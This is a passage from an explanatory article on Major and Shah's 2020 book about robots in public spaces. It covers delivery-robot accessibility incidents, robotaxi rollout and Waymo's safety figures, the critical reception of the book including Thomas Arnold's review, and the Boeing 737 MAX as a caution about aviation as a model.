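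TCAS also deals with far less crowded conditions. Its designers planned for up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, and a busy sidewalk can have more people than that within 50 meters. Using aviation's 25-second threshold, a robot moving at four miles an hour would raise an alarm about a pedestrian walking toward it from almost 80 meters away.

Engineers could shorten the threshold for a small robot because it can stop within a step or two. This ability to stop is the most important difference from aviation. An airliner can't stop in midair, so its collision-avoidance system, TCAS, has to find a safe way for it to move. A sidewalk robot usually stands still to stay safe, but doing so in a public place can be dangerous.

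In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a wide road near the university in Pittsburgh when she found a Starship delivery robot standing on the curb ramp she needed. By her account, the robot did not move as the lights changed, which left her in the road with traffic about to start. A simple rule against ever waiting on a curb ramp would have helped, and Starship could have programmed it in advance without requiring anything of Ackerman. A transponder would not have helped, because no other robot was involved.

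A robot lane might not have helped her either, because it would still have to cross the curb ramps. Lanes also need room, which is scarcest on the crowded sidewalks where robots cause the most trouble. San Francisco faced this problem in 2017, when delivery robots were adding to congestion and endangering older people with disabilities. The city limited the robots instead, allowing three per company and nine altogether, keeping them to less busy districts and requiring a person to stay near each one. According to MIT News, this improved safety but may have held back innovation. Nine supervised robots were unlikely to cause much congestion, but the city could not learn from them whether a larger fleet would behave well.

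Similar disputes have arisen as fleets have grown. In September 2025, a video from West Hollywood showed a Serve Robotics delivery robot cut in front of Mark Chaney as he rode a mobility scooter, then stop, causing them to collide. Later that year, thousands of people in Chicago signed a petition asking the city to suspend its delivery robot trial until it released safety and accessibility data. Nobody had asked these residents whether they wanted to take part in a trial, whereas pilots accept the rules of the air when they apply for a license.

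No single authority has the power over streets that the FAA has over American airspace. Moe and Andrews (2026), in *Make Room for Robots*, divide a city block into private spaces, semipublic spaces, public rights-of-way and airspace, each governed differently. A robot that carries dinner from a restaurant kitchen to an apartment lobby passes through several of these. Product safety and liability law covers it in the kitchen, but on the sidewalk it also has to follow the city's rules, which may differ in the next city. Major and Shah's plan would therefore need agreement among many governments as well as among rival companies.

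### Major's forecast in late 2026

Major forecast robots in some cities within about three years and wider use within about ten. She expected the first services to need a lot of support from maps and infrastructure, and later ones to adapt better to new cities.

She was right about the first part. By the end of 2023, Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix and San Francisco, and Starship's robots were delivering food on many university campuses. But it was a fairly safe prediction, because Waymo had opened its driverless service near Phoenix to the public in October 2020, the month the book came out.

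The second part has until about 2030 to come true, and robotaxis are on course. Waymo has since expanded to Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and other cities, while Baidu runs driverless taxis in China. In Las Vegas, Motional now competes with Waymo, Zoox and Tesla, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. *Motional starts driverless Uber robotaxi service with fewer than two dozen vehicles* (2026), AiSeek's summary of the coverage, reports that permits allow up to 7,000 robotaxis in the surrounding county over the next twelve months, although observers do not expect companies to deploy that many. Sidewalk robots have spread too, but the disputes in Chicago and West Hollywood make their wide use less certain.

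Major's company, Motional, has been slower than the industry. It offered fewer than two dozen cars on Uber at its December launch, and they do not yet serve the airport. In 2020, Major warned Publishers Weekly that roboticists should expect great progress and then "unexpected roadblocks that take months or years to invent our way around". Motional's worst roadblock was financial. Aptiv stopped funding it in 2024, and the company cut much of its staff and suspended its commercial rides before Hyundai's money let it start again. According to AiSeek, further growth depends on a new vehicle and cheaper technology.

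Major's example of remote help at a broken traffic light did not cover many cars needing help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such intersections that day. But some sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Cars waiting in the road added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service. A remote operator can easily help one car, but a company also has to plan for a single event that leaves hundreds needing help.

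The safety record for bystanders is nevertheless encouraging. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer that caused serious injuries. Waymo has an interest in the result, but a modest bias in the comparison could not explain differences this large. Its later figures, up to September 2025, cover 127 million miles and show similar reductions. Even that distance is short for comparing death rates, since American drivers average only about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles.

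These figures apply only to Waymo's cars. Motional reports just over a million autonomous miles in Las Vegas, many with a safety operator on board. Those miles are far too few to show how often its cars will seriously hurt someone.

Public reporting rules cover part of what Shah asked for. In 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles on public roads, and it loosened the requirements in 2025. The order gave outsiders a way to compare companies, but it did not cover near misses or sidewalk robots that stay off roads. Companies also report to an agency that can order recalls and impose fines, whereas NASA's system works because pilots can admit mistakes to someone who can't punish them. Robots on American streets would need both compulsory crash reports, so that companies can't hide crashes, and a neutral place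 to report near misses, so that competitors can avoid similar crashes.

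## How reviewers and readers judged the book

Trade reviewers wrote about the book before anyone could test Major and Shah's forecasts, so they judged its subject and style. Thomas Arnold, who works on the same problems, wrote the most detailed criticism and thought the book left out several important things.

### Trade reviews and endorsements

In July 2020, the trade magazine Publishers Weekly called the book "timely" in a short review that otherwise mostly summarized it. MIT News opened its article on the book with robots that were disinfecting hospitals and carrying test samples during the Covid-19 pandemic. The timing was partly luck. Major and Shah must have written most of the book before the pandemic began, since one advance reader had posted a review by 18 June 2020.

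The Publishers Weekly reviewer also quoted Major and Shah's remark that, as "working moms with an ever-growing to-do list", they look forward to robots' help. Shah was more cautious when Publishers Weekly later asked whether robots could bring more equality between men and women. She said it wasn't guaranteed, because robots probably won't be able to do all the housework and people will have to work out how best to use them.

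*Library Journal*'s reviewer recommended the book to lay readers as an accessible account, "unlike dry technology books", and liked its anecdotes and chapter titles. The reviewer did not discuss whether the book's proposals would work.

The publisher's page also carries four endorsements, which count for less than reviews because publishers print only favorable ones. Henrik Christensen, a roboticist at the University of California San Diego, called the book "highly entertaining". Amy Villeneuve, a former president of Amazon Robotics, recommended it to entrepreneurs, officials and citizens. Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, called it "required reading" for anyone thinking seriously about the future.

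The fourth endorsement, by the MIT professor David Mindell, addresses the argument in more detail. Mindell wrote that the book "again demolishes" the myth that autonomous robots operate completely on their own. He knows the subject well but was hardly a neutral judge, since he had attacked the same myth in his own book *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) and teaches in Shah's department.

### Thomas Arnold's review

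Arnold, of the Human-Robot Interaction Lab at Tufts, reviewed the book for AI and Faith, a group that brings religious thinkers into debates about AI. He begins by describing his eldest daughter, who was born prematurely and needed a ventilator until she could breathe on her own. Everyone hoped she would soon stop needing it.

Arnold praises Major and Shah for looking at a robot's social setting before its abilities. On his reading, they show that calling a robot "superhuman" makes no sense until one knows how the people around it act and react. A robot arm that moves faster than any worker, for instance, gains nothing if it has to keep waiting for one. He also likes their attention to cases where designers should make it harder for people and robots to communicate. He gives no example, but one would be a delivery robot that passersby could redirect.

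Arnold first objects that Major and Shah apply the idea of *affordances*, the actions that a design invites, to robots without noting how much work others had done on affordances and norms together. A door handle, for example, invites people to pull. Arnold names Vasanth Sarathy, who studied the problem in the same Tufts laboratory, and borrows an example from him. A robot can learn from a vase's shape how to pick it up without dropping it. But to know whether it is allowed to, the robot needs to know whether the vase holds a flower or a loved one's ashes, and what that means to the family.

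The book has 21 pages of references, according to its library catalog record, so Major and Shah did not ignore research in general. But Shah told MINDWORKS that work on modeling norms was "really just at its beginning". If Arnold is right, that understates what other laboratories had done. The omission matters little to a general reader, but an engineer who used the book as a guide could waste time on problems that others had already described. Arnold concedes, though, that his field "still struggles" with norms, so Major and Shah had no finished solution to report.

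Arnold also wanted more of the book's cases to concern disability, and cited the Pittsburgh robot that blocked a wheelchair user's way off the road. His reason was partly practical, because disability studies is a rich source of design research. A designer who has worked out how a robot should treat someone who can't step aside, or can't see it, has solved a harder version of the problem of how robots should treat people in general.

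In August 2020, before the book came out, Haben Girma (2020), a deafblind lawyer and disability advocate, described testing a sidewalk robot. She stopped and turned to face it with her guide dog, Mylo, hoping it would recognize a pedestrian and go around. It stopped about a foot from the dog's nose and stayed there. Girma felt Mylo tense through her arm, but flashing lights or louder brakes would not have alerted her. The book's publisher compares working robots to service animals, and here a service animal had to deal with a robot that failed to go around a pedestrian.

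The book gives disability some attention, since MIT News's account of it includes the San Francisco delivery robots that endangered older people with disabilities. But Arnold's objection mostly stands, because disabled people appear there as a reason to control robots, and he wanted Major and Shah to learn from them about design. Researchers have since taken up the approach he had in mind. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), for example, draws on joint work by people with mobility disabilities and robot makers. It also cites observations in an American city, where some passersby helped stuck robots and others ignored them. A company that relies on such help assumes that whoever passes by is physically able to give it.

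A robot usually has to record people to learn how they behave in public, and Arnold thinks Major and Shah say too little about the norms this may break. Someone walking into a clinic may not mind a stranger seeing them but may object to a machine storing video of them. Bystanders have the strongest grounds to object because they never agreed to deal with the robot.

Shah says researchers lack data on local behavior, and collecting it would take more recording, which makes this objection more pressing. Her main answer to such worries is education. She told MINDWORKS that she fears "the questions that are not asked at the beginning" of a project. As associate dean, she was working with dozens of MIT faculty members to put ethical questions into ordinary computing courses, because students might treat a separate ethics class as a formality. Engineers with this training may think about privacy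 sooner, but they would still need rules on what data a robot's maker can keep.

Finally, Arnold asks about the people who prepare the data. Referring to the book's line about the village that raises a robot, he wonders "which villagers will be doing the training and with what support". He points to *Ghost Work* (2019), in which Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri describe the poorly protected people who label images and do other small online tasks for supposedly automatic services. These workers may never meet the robot they help train. They are neither supervisors nor bystanders, so a book organized around those two groups can easily miss them.

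The last two objections both applied to a case that *MIT Technology Review* reported in December 2022. Test versions of the Roomba had taken pictures inside homes in 2020, including one of a woman on the toilet. Contract workers in Venezuela, who labeled such images so that the robots could learn to recognize objects, had shared some of them in online groups. The maker, iRobot, said that the people testing the robots had agreed to the recording. Major and Shah consider the Roomba a mere tool, but both of Arnold's questions already applied to it in 2020, the year their book came out.

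Shah's work on learning from a few examples could reduce the amount of labeling, but it would not improve the pay or conditions of the people who still do it. She explained the method to MINDWORKS with subway trains, which run up and down a line in the same way in Boston and New York. Bostonians call a train inbound until it reaches Park Street, in the middle of the system, and outbound after that. New Yorkers say uptown or downtown, and change the word only when the train turns around at the end of the line. If a person marks just the points where the word changes, the machine can work out which two states that person has in mind, so nobody has to label every stretch of track.

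Major and Shah recommend "expert analysis" of the social settings that robots enter, and Arnold ends by asking what kind of cultural expertise that should include. Better engineering can't settle this question, because even if a robotic arm could one day feed a dying parent safely, a son or daughter might still want, or need, to do it.

### Readers' complaints

Goodreads readers had given the book 92 ratings, averaging about 3.6 out of 5, and written 17 reviews. This is weak evidence, since the readers were self-selected and one had stopped after 20 pages.

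Repetition is the most common complaint. Seven of the 17 reviewers mention it, counting one who gave up on the book and described it as "stating the obvious in 20 different ways". Two of the seven thought the repetition helped drive the points home. Another suggested that the ideas are hard to put in order because they are so closely connected, and still wanted to buy copies to give away.

Four of the 17 reviews are advance reviews that also appear on NetGalley, and none of them mentions repetition. The other 13 reviewers made seven complaints about it, which is a lot. The advance reviews deserve some caution anyway, because one consists almost entirely of the publisher's description, and another NetGalley member recommended the book for its insights into what will happen "when robots take over and enslave us", which the book is not about.

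One Goodreads reader complained that the book barely mentions any new robots and would have liked pictures of them, while *Library Journal* found it full of real-life examples. Both could be right. The examples reviewers mention include autopilots, crashes, the Roomba and Jibo, a social robot for the home that failed commercially. These support an argument about how people and machines interact, but they would disappoint someone hoping to read about the latest robots.

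A harsher reader wrote that Major and Shah know only aerospace, drones and self-driving cars and have "no clue" about the long history of robots in manufacturing. This is wrong about Shah, who worked on manufacturing robots at Boeing and has put robots on assembly lines. It may be a fairer criticism of the book, since reviewers describe its history as coming mainly from aviation and spaceflight.

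More factory history would have helped Major and Shah's case that robot makers should share safety rules. Engineers at Northwestern University invented the "cobot" in the 1990s, and in 2016 the International Organization for Standardization published limits on how hard a collaborative robot may press against or strike each part of the body. So rival manufacturers already had a common safety rule for robots that touch people, which is a closer precedent than anything in aviation.

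The same reader said that the authors ignore regulation, but other accounts of the book contradict this. In its description, the publisher promises a "sea change" in how governments regulate the tech industry, and MIT News says the authors draw on the FAA and on San Francisco's limits on delivery robots. Another Goodreads reader praised the book's suggestions for policymakers, including standards that would push companies to design with people in mind.

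More seriously, some readers doubted that companies would cooperate. One thought that getting rival robots to communicate sounded "near impossible" because of corporate greed, and another was nervous about how much the plan depends on sharing data. They were right to worry, because Major and Shah's explanation of how everyone would benefit from a common system doesn't give any one company a reason to go first.

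### Aviation as a role model

In *Laura Major and Julie Shah on What to Expect*, Danaylov (2020) lists whether the aerospace industry is a good role model at all as one topic of a 90-minute interview. The question was awkward when Danaylov posted the interview on 10 November 2020, because the Boeing 737 MAX had been out of service for 20 months after two crashes that killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manuals, and the FAA had delegated much of the safety approval to Boeing employees.

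The 737 MAX also shows the risk in something Shah admires about aviation. She told MINDWORKS that putting a computer between the pilot and the aircraft let engineers design fuel-saving planes that no person could fly unaided. Pilots could fly the 737 MAX unaided, but Boeing added the automatic system because larger, more efficient engines had changed how the plane handled. The system made a more economical design possible, but the crews did not know what it was doing.

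Major and Shah could fairly reply that these crashes support their views on design. The pilots were supervising an automatic system they could neither observe nor predict, a problem human factors engineers had warned about for decades. The crashes are stronger evidence against the idea that an agency like the FAA would keep a robot industry safe, because such an agency can come to rely too much on the companies it oversees.

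Major told MINDWORKS that she hopes automation will bring roads closer to the safety record of air travel, and that aviation added its automation in layers over decades. A critic can share that hope and still doubt that companies competing to put robots on the street will introduce them as gradually.

### Citations, courses and translation

The book's reach was modest, and scholars seem to have made little use of it. *Intelligent humanoids in manufacturing to address worker shortage and skill gaps* (2023), a paper on Tesla's Optimus robot, cites it. Georgia Tech (2026), where Major first discovered the field, has a course for students who build prototypes, but it assigns *Human-Robot Interaction: An Introduction*, a textbook by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues that also came out in 2020 and is free to read online. This is only one course, and a textbook suits such students better than a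 book for general readers. But one student wrote on Goodreads in 2024 that Major and Shah's book had inspired them to contact a human-robot interaction laboratory at their college, where they expected to do research.

The World Economic Forum republished MIT News's article in October 2020, which probably brought the argument to more people than the trade reviews did. The national press appears to have given the book little attention. By contrast, *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and *The Times Literary Supplement* all reviewed *The New Breed* (2021), in which Kate Darling, another MIT researcher, argues that people should think of robots as they do of domestic animals.

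The rights agency lists only one translation, into Chinese. The bookseller Tenlong gives the title of the simplified Chinese edition as 未來機器人暢想, roughly "Imagining the Robots of the Future", which leaves out the English title's joke about pregnancy.
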